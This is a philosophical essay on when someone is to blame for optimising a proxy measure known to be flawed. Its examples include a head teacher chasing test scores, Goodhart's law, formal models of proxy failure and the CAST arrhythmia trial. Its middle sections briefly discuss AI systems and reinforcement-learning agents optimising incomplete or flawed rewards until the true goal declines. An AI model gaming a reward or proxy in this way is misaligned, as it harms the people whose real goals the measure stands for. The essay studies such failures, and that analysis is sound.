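# Moral responsibility for optimising a measure known to be flawed

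## Proxy measures, known flaws and the conditions of blame

People and institutions often cannot observe what they are trying to achieve, so they track a number as a proxy. Education ministries use test scores to measure learning, and health insurers use the cost of each patient's care to identify the patients in greatest need. Most people who use such numbers know that they do not always track the goal. If someone raises the number anyway and the goal suffers, did she act wrongly, does she deserve blame, and how far does her knowledge of the flaw settle either question? Moral philosophers have written a great deal about what a person must know before blame is fair, but their usual examples are poisoners and careless pilots rather than managers using league tables, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to measures.

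A hypothetical head teacher runs a primary school. Each spring the local education authority tests her pupils in reading and mathematics, publishes the results, and replaces heads whose schools stay near the bottom. She moves teaching hours from science, history and music to the two tested subjects. The scores go up, but her pupils leave knowing less about other subjects than earlier pupils did.

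The head teacher's target is what her job requires her to bring about, which is her pupils' learning. The test score is a proxy measure, a quantity that people use in place of the target because it is easier to observe. She is optimising when she chooses an action because it raises the proxy measure. A head who moves an hour from music to reading because half the class cannot read is instead pursuing the target, even if the score rises by just as much. Gaming is the narrower practice of raising the measure in ways that the agent knows do not serve the target. The clearest case would be a head who corrects the answer sheets after the children have gone home. The timetable cuts are harder to classify because extra reading lessons do teach reading, so she is gaming only if she knows that the swap does her pupils no good on balance. The education authority, which picked the test and attached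 the penalty, is the measure-setter.

The worry that pressure spoils a measure has two classic statements, both from the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience after its monetary authorities changed their methods in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The text is a reprint of a paper from a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, credits it with the first reference to Goodhart's law. In the wording quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart has since called this a throwaway line, according to Radix UK's *Big data*. The best-known version comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern, which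 FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". By "target" she means the number people have to hit, which is the proxy measure and not the target in the sense above. The social scientist Donald T. Campbell reached much the same conclusion in a 1976 paper, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably got there first. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator in making decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the processes it is used to monitor. Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell’s Law*, takes this to explain why high-stakes testing leads to cheating and a narrower curriculum.

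Both laws describe tendencies, so neither implies that this test will fail these pupils this year. Campbell granted that achievement tests "may well be valuable indicators" of what a school achieves under normal teaching, so part of the flaw appears only when there is pressure to raise scores. Proxy failure occurs when the target gets worse as someone drives up the proxy measure. This can happen in several ways, which can be described mathematically. Manheim and Garrabrant's account of overoptimisation also includes a milder case, in which further pushing achieves nothing, but the harmful case matters most for questions of blame.

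### What the head teacher knows

"She knew the test was flawed" can mean that she had general, specific or observed knowledge of the flaw. This distinction is the report's own, and the labels are not standard.

General knowledge is knowing that every measure is imperfect. The head teacher has it if she has been taught Goodhart's law, and probably even if she hasn't. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that some forms of the distortion are "not only common, but unavoidable due to the nature of metrics". If general knowledge were enough for blame, anyone who used a measure would be to blame for whatever damage followed, which is too broad. But because she has this knowledge, the head teacher cannot defend herself by claiming she thought the score was perfect.

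Specific knowledge is knowing how a particular measure diverges from its target. The head teacher has read the test specification and knows that the test has no science questions, so taking an hour from science won't lower the score, however much her pupils' knowledge of science declines. She can predict that they will know less science, but not how much less.

Observed knowledge means she knows that pursuing the measure is doing harm now. In October the secondary school that takes her leavers writes to say that they have arrived far behind in science, unlike pupils from earlier years. One letter is weak evidence, but suppose she asks for the entry tests, sees the same drop two years running, can find no other cause, and draws up the same timetable for next September.

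People usually acquire these three kinds of knowledge in that order, but not always. A head teacher might see her leavers struggle while scores rise and have no idea which feature of the test explains it. She has observed knowledge without specific knowledge. Someone with specific knowledge can also act with great care. A head who knows exactly what the test leaves out can keep a weekly science lesson for that reason and set a short quiz of her own each term.

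This section uses "know" slightly loosely, because blame may not require knowledge in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) retells a case of Gideon Rosen's in which Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real. Dorfman's belief is true, but he has too little reason for it to count as knowledge, and he seems no less to blame. Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough to meet the epistemic condition for blame. Others require the belief to be reasonable, and a few think it need not even be true. So the head teacher gains little by pointing out that she had only staffroom gossip to go on, if she believed the gossip and it was right.

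### Wrong acts, justifications and excuses

An act can be wrong even if the person who did it is not blameworthy, or culpable, which means deserving blame for it. Suppose the authority's handbook mistakenly states that the reading paper covers the science syllabus and that heads can safely merge science into reading. The head teacher relies on this and cuts science lessons. Her pupils lose out for no good reason, so the cut was wrong, at least if wrongness depends on an act's effects and not on the agent's beliefs. But she had every reason to trust the handbook, so blaming her seems unfair.

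Some philosophers think a person can also be blameworthy without doing wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, ties blameworthiness to whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On his view, a head teacher who cut science to earn a bonus, convinced that she was wronging her pupils, would be to blame even if the extra reading turned out to be exactly what they needed.

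The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) distinguished two ways to answer an accusation. People who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that what they did was bad, while people who offer an excuse admit that it was bad but do not accept "full, or even any, responsibility". "Children who cannot read cannot learn science either, so reading had to come first" is a justification, and "The handbook told me that the test covered science" is an excuse. Austin's phrase "full, or even any" allows for excuses that only reduce the blame.

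Whether the head teacher was justified or only excused affects what she may do next. If she was justified, she may do the same again next year, and other schools may copy her. If she was excused by ignorance, the excuse no longer applies once she has taken in the entry test results. Many defences of flawed measures could be claims of either kind. "Everyone uses test scores, and there was nothing better" might mean that using them was right, or that it was a mistake nobody could have expected her to see. The two claims need different evidence.

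The boundary between the two defences is not perfectly sharp. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both clear a person of blame, but that philosophers and lawyers have found it hard to agree on how they differ. She contrasts both with diplomatic immunity, which does not clear a person of blame. Similarly, a head whose contract makes her impossible to dismiss escapes the penalty but may still be to blame.

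### Control and awareness

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility, and take them to be sufficient together. The control condition concerns whether the person acted freely enough. If the authority had written the timetable itself and sent inspectors to enforce it, the head teacher could fairly claim that she didn't meet this condition. The threat to her job is harder to judge, because she could still have refused. The epistemic condition concerns what she must know or believe, or be able to know. Philosophers used to consider it the easy one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that changed about twenty years ago. The same entry lists four things a person might have to be aware of before she is to blame.

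To be blameworthy, a person may have to know that she is doing the thing she is blamed for. A head teacher who approves a timetable that her deputy's software produced, without seeing that it no longer includes science, knows that she is approving a timetable but not that she is cutting science.

The requirement that she be aware of the act's moral significance has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form requires her to believe that the cut is wrong overall. The weaker form requires only that she be aware of the features that make it wrong, for instance that children will go without something they need. The difference matters for measures because people who optimise them often think "it is a pity about science, but worth it". Someone who thinks this meets only the weaker requirement, because she is aware of the loss but does not believe that she is doing wrong on balance.

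Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a consequence to be blamed for it. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas, require a belief that an event of that particular kind could result. Others require only a more general belief that someone might be harmed. A head with only general knowledge of the flaw believes at most that it may do some harm somewhere, so she is not to blame for the lost science on the first view but might be on the second. Many writers require only that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable, in which case it may be enough that she could have worked it out.

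Finally, blame may depend on what alternatives people thought they had. Neil Levy holds that people are blameworthy only if they believed they had alternatives and understood their significance. On this view, a head teacher who sincerely believes that the only alternative to chasing scores is closure of the school is not to blame. Carolina Sartorio disagrees. She argues that such a belief is no excuse if it played no part in the head teacher's deliberation, because he or she would have chased the scores anyway. Theories of blame divide mainly over how much of all this a person must have consciously in mind, and whether being able to notice it is enough.

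### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers have the sharpest definitions of the states of mind in which people do harm, though nobody proposes to prosecute the head teacher. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for American legislatures, and its drafters hoped to persuade legislators to replace vague words such as "maliciously" with four terms. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these run from most to least culpable. In every example, the harm is that the head teacher's pupils learn less science.

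A person brings about a result purposely when it is her conscious object to do so. The head teacher would meet this condition if she cut science because she wanted children to leave her school knowing nothing about evolution. People who optimise a measure rarely cause damage purposely, because they normally want the score and would prefer to get it without the damage.

A person acts knowingly when she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause the result. A head who has seen entry test scores fall for two years, understands why they fell, and keeps the same timetable for a third year is acting knowingly.

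Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Say the science coordinator has warned her that the pupils will probably fall behind. She thinks the warning may well be right, but she wants to climb the league table, and she goes ahead without arranging any check.

Negligence involves no such awareness. A negligent person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against. Here the head does the timetable in an afternoon with last year's scores in front of her, and it doesn't occur to her to ask what the lost hours were for, though any competent head would have asked. The head who trusted the handbook overlooked the same risk, but she was not negligent, because a reasonable person in her place would have overlooked it too.

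For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires the lapse to be a "gross deviation" from the expected standard. That is a threshold for punishment, and ordinary moral blame can presumably start lower. The requirement that the risk be "unjustifiable" matters more. Someone who uses a measure she knows to be flawed takes a risk knowingly, but she is not reckless if the risk was worth taking, so an argument about recklessness can turn into an argument about justification.

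The three grades of knowledge match these states of mind only loosely, with observed corresponding to knowing, specific to reckless, and general to negligent. The grades describe what she knows about the measure, whereas the legal terms describe her relation to the harm, which also depends on what she does with that knowledge. With specific knowledge, she may not be at fault at all if she gives a termly science quiz, or may be merely negligent if she has a bad habit of not thinking about what she knows.

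On one view, she does nothing wrong as long as the test, despite its flaws, is the best measure of learning she has. Volitionists (the term used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*) would blame her only if she consciously believed she was doing wrong, either when she made the cuts or at an earlier point that explains her ignorance. Other philosophers would blame her if she knowingly ran a risk, or overlooked one she could and should have noticed. Still others look mainly at what she cared about, and would blame her if the cuts showed too little concern for the children.

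## When optimising a flawed measure does harm

Most of these views make blame depend at least partly on what the head teacher could foresee. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are too general to establish what that was. More recently, researchers have tried to identify when raising a measure damages the target. Their work gives an optimiser some grounds for predicting what will be harmed, but very little for predicting when the harm will occur.

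The term "proxy failure" comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They apply it to any divergence between a measure and its target, but here it covers only cases where the target gets worse. Their first case is from Hanoi, where in 1902 French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague offered a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead, and residents brought in thousands. Then tailless rats began to appear around the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them live to breed, and some people started farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

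John and colleagues argue that there is pressure towards proxy failure whenever people gain or lose by a measure and it can be raised in ways that do nothing for the goal. Both conditions hold at the school, where the head's job depends on scores that she could raise by drilling past papers. Proxy failure doesn't have to be intended, so it could happen even under a perfectly honest head. Addictive drugs, for example, act on dopamine, which the brain uses as a rough signal of value, without any intent to cheat on the brain's part.

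Pressure to optimise a measure does not always make it fail. Grades can inflate everywhere and still rank pupils correctly, and some measures have such a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can raise one without raising the other. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems are more likely to fail, but they admit that nobody has rigorously tested this.

### What happens to the things a measure omits

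In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of an AI system whose objective omits some of what its designers care about. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the same model fits other proxies, including test scores, and asks when optimising them would do harm.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. At a school, the features might be how well the pupils read and how much science they know. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The true value of a state depends on all the features, while the proxy measure depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so only some states are feasible. Increasing any feature always uses resources, and increasing a feature that the proxy includes always raises the proxy. The optimiser moves between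 feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the head teacher has pushed the reading score as high as it will go, and her school still teaches one hour of science. Dropping that hour would not lower the score, and spending it on reading would raise the score a little, so the score was not yet as high as it could go. The same argument works for any omitted feature still above its minimum.

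The argument holds only if the features compete for the same resources. If knowing some science helps children read, the head would lower her school's marks by cutting all of it, and the theorem would not apply to her school. The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. If science mattered very little compared with reading, a school that taught none might be the best one available.

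### A school with two subjects

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which he calls happiness and beauty. Here they can stand for reading and science. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the school to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra point in a subject doubles the resources that subject needs, so a lopsided combination needs more than a balanced one with the same total.

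The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A head who maximises x alone ends up with y at zero and x at about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25. If her school started at (3, 3), a total of 6, the total has fallen by about 1.75. If it started at (2, 2), a total of 4, the total has risen by about 0.25. The measure, the flaw and the final state are the same in both cases.

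Suppose the head leaves science alone until the resources run out, and only then starts cutting it. From (3, 3) she can raise reading to about 3.58 using spare capacity, which takes the total to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, every gain in reading lowers science by more than it raises reading. At (4, 2) the total is back down to 6, and raising reading by the last quarter of a point then lowers science by two points.

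Starting from (2, 2), the total rises to 6, also at (4, 2), and then falls to 4.25 in the same way. So this head's case is also a proxy failure, even though her pupils end up slightly better off than when she started.

### Compactness and the two Balance conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition under which optimising eventually does harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the states that the available resources allow and that reach a given level of true value, ignoring the lower limits on features. For every such level, the set of these states must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the features further and further in one direction must eventually exceed the available resources or bring true value below that level. They prove that when Compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that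 an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth rejects the condition as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted feature may be unable to fall far enough to do harm. The two-subject school satisfies Compactness, but the head who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because science cannot go below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales x + y so that it can never fall below a fixed floor, without changing how the states rank. Optimising x still leads away from the best state, but Compactness no longer holds. Presumably there is some limit to how badly a primary school can educate its pupils, so a condition that rules this out can't explain the harm.

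He offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that maximises true value, some omitted feature is above its lowest value. When this holds, the theorem implies that maximising the proxy never produces the best result. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some omitted feature is above its lowest value now and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present state. When this holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than doing nothing.

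The two-subject school satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point because the best state includes plenty of science. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), because no science and excellent reading would be a small improvement on (2, 2).

Actual Balance assumes much of what a critic of the measure wants to show, which is that losing the omitted feature altogether would be worse than the status quo. The theorem adds that optimising the measure leads to that loss. But a head teacher can assess the assumption without measuring anything, by asking whether a school that taught no science at all would be worse than hers is today, however well its pupils read. Neth shows that the condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, so the head teacher doesn't have to put a number on education.

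Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best feasible state minus the true value of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the starting state minus the true value of the state that maximises the proxy, so it is negative when optimising improves on the status quo.

| Starting state | Value at the start | Value at the end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
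|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Someone deciding whether to find and use a better measure would weigh the ideal loss against the resources needed. The difference between the two losses matters more for blame. Parents at the school that started at (3, 3) can complain that the head left things worse than she found them, while parents at the other school can complain only that she missed a much better result or that she carried on after the total had peaked.

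### Four ways for a measure and its target to part

The model covers measures that leave something out. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link to the goal, some of which are easier to predict than others.

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. If a measure equals the target plus random error, then selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose the education authority assumes that the ten schools with the best results are the ten best schools. Some will have made the list because of an unusually able year group, and on average the ten will be less good than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. The mechanism is also the easiest to predict, since anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can estimate the shortfall. But in their basic model the top schools are still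 better than average, so the predictable result is disappointment rather than harm.

In the extremal mechanism, optimising leads out of the conditions in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. A simple rule may have been accurate in the ordinary range and fail outside it, or the world may work differently there. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. Suppose that studies of schools with four to seven hours of reading a week found that each extra hour helped. A head teacher who schedules fifteen hours can know that she is taking a risk by going beyond the evidence, but she can't foresee from it what harm will result.

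In the causal mechanism, the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the measure and the target. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place many windmills may slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. At the school, children who read a lot tend to have wide vocabularies and good comprehension. If the head drills her pupils on the test's word list, their vocabulary marks will go up, but their comprehension may not change. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen without uncertainty or mistaken belief. Anyone who understands why the measure and the target usually go together can therefore predict it, though a head who has only noticed the correlation may be surprised.

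In the adversarial mechanism, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. The officials in Hanoi could have predicted that people would look for the cheapest way to supply rat tails, because the officials were paying for tails. Rat farms would have been harder to predict. Incentives usually make it foreseeable that some gaming will happen, but not what form it will take. How much a person can foresee also depends on her position. A head teacher who alters answer sheets knows exactly what she is doing to the scores, but for the authority her fraud is an adversarial response that it can, at most, anticipate in general terms.

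### When the highest scores are mostly error

The conclusion that luck brings nothing worse than disappointment depends on the kind of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also start from a measure that equals the goal plus an error, and at first assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then examine how the correlation between measure and goal changes as one selects a smaller and smaller group with the highest scores.

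A thin-tailed error, such as one that follows the normal distribution, is almost never enormous, so the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With a heavy-tailed error, enormous values are rare but not negligible, and the most extreme scores may be nearly all error. If the goal also has a limited range, selecting more strictly by the measure first improves the expected result and then makes it sharply worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, in contrast with a weak one, where further selection is useless. Even in the strong case, the expected result in this model falls back only to what a random choice would have given. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the measure is an excellent guide among the very highest scorers.

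How selective one can safely be depends heavily on whether the measure's errors are heavy-tailed or normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors are heavy-tailed and the measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their rough formula would allow selection down to about one candidate in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99.

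They also construct a worst case by dropping the assumption of independence. If the error has its thickest tail where the goal is least met, optimising the measure can make the expected result worse without limit. Something a little like this could happen in a school league table. If the largest errors come from schools that cheat, and those schools teach the least, the very top of the table will fill with bad schools.

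Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to two cases where the goal and the error depend on each other. In one, both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation again fades, but the goal keeps rising, which they call the benign form of the law. In the other, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is thinner, so tail thickness alone is not a reliable warning. The labels also change meaning between the papers. In 2025, "strong" means that the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" means only that it stays short of its maximum.

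A head teacher probably could not use any of this to make a forecast, because she would need to know how the largest errors behave, and those are the ones she has seen least often. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that in real settings people have access to neither the goal nor the error. She can still take it as a warning that a good correlation under ordinary conditions is poor evidence that chasing exceptional scores is safe. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's toy simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the option that the measure ranked highest scored 986 on the goal, while the best option scored 56,539. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about practice.

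### No date of failure

Neth acknowledges that his argument implies little about timing, quoting Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead". The theorem describes where optimising ends up if it continues. Predicting how soon the harm will come would take assumptions about the route there, which the model doesn't make. The model also leaves out uncertainty, strategic behaviour and changes unrelated to the optimiser. The head teacher may retire, or the authority may add a science paper, long before her school stops teaching science altogether.

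Simulations suggest that decline is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised artificial agents for flawed rewards in many small artificial environments, such as grids to cross. They varied how much the flawed rewards differed from the true one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, performance on the true reward rose at first and then fell as the optimisation grew stronger. The figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for schools. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because many of the flawed rewards were close to the true one and did not simply omit part of it. But it does count against claiming in hindsight that anyone who optimises a flawed measure must have known it would do harm.

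### What each grade of knowledge lets the optimiser foresee

With only general knowledge of the flaw, the head teacher can foresee that the best scores will be somewhat inflated and that people whose jobs depend on scores will look for easy ways to raise them. She can't foresee that science will suffer, or even that her pupils will be worse off on balance, since optimising a flawed measure may still improve on the status quo, as it does from (2, 2).

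Specific knowledge makes the harm much easier to predict. Once the head knows that the test omits science, and that science and reading compete for the same hours, she can work out that repeatedly adding reading time will eventually take time from science. She will never see a reason to stop in the scores. Whether this is a loss overall depends on how much science matters, which a teacher is well placed to judge. But she can't tell how near the turning point is. At (3, 3) the first gains in reading involve no loss, and a head who is still making such gains may reasonably believe that the measure is working.

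Observed knowledge largely removes the problem of timing, because the harm has already begun. If the head understands the cause, she can expect the same loss next year from the same timetable, and a larger one if she cuts further, at least where each gain requires a larger loss than the last, as in the two-subject school. If she has seen the decline without knowing its cause, she can foresee that it may continue, but not which change would end it. Neth warns that the effects of optimising may be delayed, and that a target may decline for unrelated reasons. The October letter shows the delay, since it describes children who have already left. Once the head has two years of entry tests and has ruled out other causes, she can predict what will happen to the next year group without a theorem.

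## The view that a flawed measure is justified when it is the best available

A head teacher who has read the test specification and seen her leavers' science marks cannot claim that the harm surprised her. She might still argue that she did nothing wrong, because she had to run the school on some measure and every other available measure was worse. On this defence, we should judge an act by the evidence and options the person had at the time. If that is right, she has a justification and doesn't need an excuse.

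### Jill and the three drugs

The best-known argument for judging acts this way uses a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) reports that Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980, and sets out a version by Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure him. If she gives him nothing, he will become permanently incurable. Drug A would cure him completely and drug C would kill him, but she cannot tell from her evidence which is which.

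Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For A and C it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, and for B it is 40. Most people agree that Jill should prescribe B.

Jill knows that either A or C would be better for John than B, but she still seems to act well in giving him B. The head teacher can claim to be in the same position. Some other timetable would serve her pupils better than the one that scores best, but she can't tell which, and a bad guess might do them much more harm. If Jill does nothing wrong by giving a drug she knows to be second best, then knowing that a measure is flawed does not by itself make using it wrong.

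Philosophers disagree about why Jill should give B. On the Objective View, a person ought to do whatever is in fact best, so Jill ought to give A. On the Subjective View, she ought to do what she believes is best. Zimmerman defends the Prospective View, on which she ought to choose the option with the greatest expected value given her evidence. *Living with Uncertainty*, which discusses Zimmerman's 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, repeats a variant in which the last two views conflict because Jill believes one drug is best while her evidence favours another. On the Prospective View she ought to follow the evidence, so that view does not support a head who sincerely trusts the test against all the evidence.

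Jackson argued that a guide to action has to be something the agent can use. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes his claim that when we act, "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time".

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* sets out a reply for someone who holds the Objective View. Conscientious people avoid acts they know to be wrong because they can usually find one that is permissible. Jill can't, so she settles for a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one. On this reading, the head who relies on the test acts wrongly but has an excuse. A compromise is to say that "ought" has two senses, so that Jill objectively ought to give A but subjectively ought to give B. That would satisfy most heads, since the subjective sense is the one people can follow when they have to make a decision.

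Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument for a single, evidence-based "ought" also counts against his own view. Her example is Harry, a doctor whose patient has a tremor. If Harry does nothing, at worst the tremor continues and the patient loses the use of a foot. With either of two treatments, the worst outcome includes losing the use of a hand, which is far more serious. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. Zimmerman rejected the Objective View because a conscientious doctor would knowingly go against it, and by that standard he would have to reject the Prospective View too.

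Harry's ignorance is much like that of a head who has only general knowledge of a flaw in the measure. Both doctors respond to uncertainty by choosing the safer option. So these cases support cautious use of a measure that nobody fully trusts, but not pushing the score as high as it will go.

### What people would use instead

Waiting for a better measure has drawbacks. Children who start school this September need to learn to read before the education authority has designed a test that covers science. If the authority drops the present test before the new one is ready, it may go several years without noticing which schools are failing to teach reading.

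Without the scores, somebody will also still make the decisions they used to inform. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers largely because outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed stricter rules for comparing the costs and benefits of its projects as powerful opponents challenged those projects. A fixed rule leaves less room for favouritism. Without scores, the authority might use inspectors' impressions and parents' complaints to choose which heads to replace, which could favour a head who was friendly with the inspector. Impressions are proxy measures too, and their errors are harder for anyone else to find.

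Protection from suspicion is a good reason for an authority to have a measure, but it is weaker evidence that the measure is accurate. Officials who adopt numbers for this reason may keep one because it looks impartial, however badly it tracks the target.

A rule can be unfair to the people it is applied to even when it is the best predictor available. Heydari Fard imagines a woman whose watch has disappeared from her office. Six strangers are in the room, one of them African American, and the woman knows that African Americans commit 60 per cent of the crimes in her country. She concludes that he is the most likely thief. Heydari Fard thinks her conclusion may be rational by the standards of decision theory, but that the woman is still to blame. A group's share of national crime is very weak evidence of who in one office took a watch, but the worry about unfairness would remain with better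 statistics.

A defender of the Prospective View can count unfair treatment as a bad outcome and weight it heavily. Zimmerman's view requires something like this, because it assumes that people can put a value on outcomes before deciding which acts are permissible. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to judge people this way whatever the outcome will reject that assumption, and might hold that it is wrong to use even the best available measure.

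### HIV drugs and the arrhythmia trial

The defence has faced a harder test in medicine than in schools. Doctors want patients to live longer or feel better, but it can take years to show that a drug achieves either. Researchers can instead use a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory value or other sign that takes the place of those outcomes. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted rules for accelerated approval, which let it license a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials, and the agency can withdraw the drug if they don't confirm the benefit.

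The defence is strongest in the case of HIV. Researchers tracked the amount of virus in the blood and the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In March 1996 the FDA approved the drug indinavir on the basis of these markers. The following year Hammer and colleagues reported a trial in which 11 per cent of patients taking two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 per cent of those who also took indinavir. Most untreated patients could expect to die of the disease, so waiting for that trial would have led to more deaths.

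The markers were fallible even there. In the Concorde trial of an earlier drug, zidovudine, people without symptoms who started treatment at once had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but they were no less likely to develop AIDS or die over three years.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had a much worse result. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Researchers had studied whether suppressing the beats helped in the 1970s and 1980s, but Wiki Journal Club describes their studies as too small to be conclusive. Doctors therefore knew that the beats were associated with a higher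 risk of death and that the drugs suppressed them, but nobody had shown that suppressing them saved lives.

Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a planned total of 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had recently had a heart attack and had a weakened ventricle and few or no symptoms from their arrhythmia. They first tried the drugs openly. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* reports that only patients in whom a drug suppressed 80 to 90 per cent of the arrhythmia continued to the randomised comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well to a drug, as judged by the proxy measure of arrhythmia suppression.

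The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989, after following the patients for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that 8.3 per cent of patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5 per cent on placebo, a difference it calls highly significant. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than twice as common among patients who took them. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused deaths. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because the patients had faced only a moderate risk of dying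 from arrhythmia.

If we judge the doctors who prescribed these drugs before 1989 by the evidence they had, whether they acted wrongly depends on how good their other options looked, not on the later death count. For most HIV patients, the alternative to an unproven drug was a fatal disease. The heart patients had few or no symptoms, and their doctors could have left the extra beats untreated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 95 per cent of the patients on placebo were alive after a year, against 90 per cent of those on a drug.

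The defence is easy to misapply here because "best available" can describe either a measure or an act. Counting extra beats may well have been the best way to tell whether an arrhythmia drug was having an effect, but still a poor reason to prescribe one. Even when a measure has no rival, leaving things as they are can be better than acting on it. The doctors' evidence made treatment a reasonable guess, since the beats were a real risk factor, but it did not clearly favour treatment over leaving patients alone. After April 1989, a doctor who kept prescribing encainide or flecainide to such patients could not use this defence at all.

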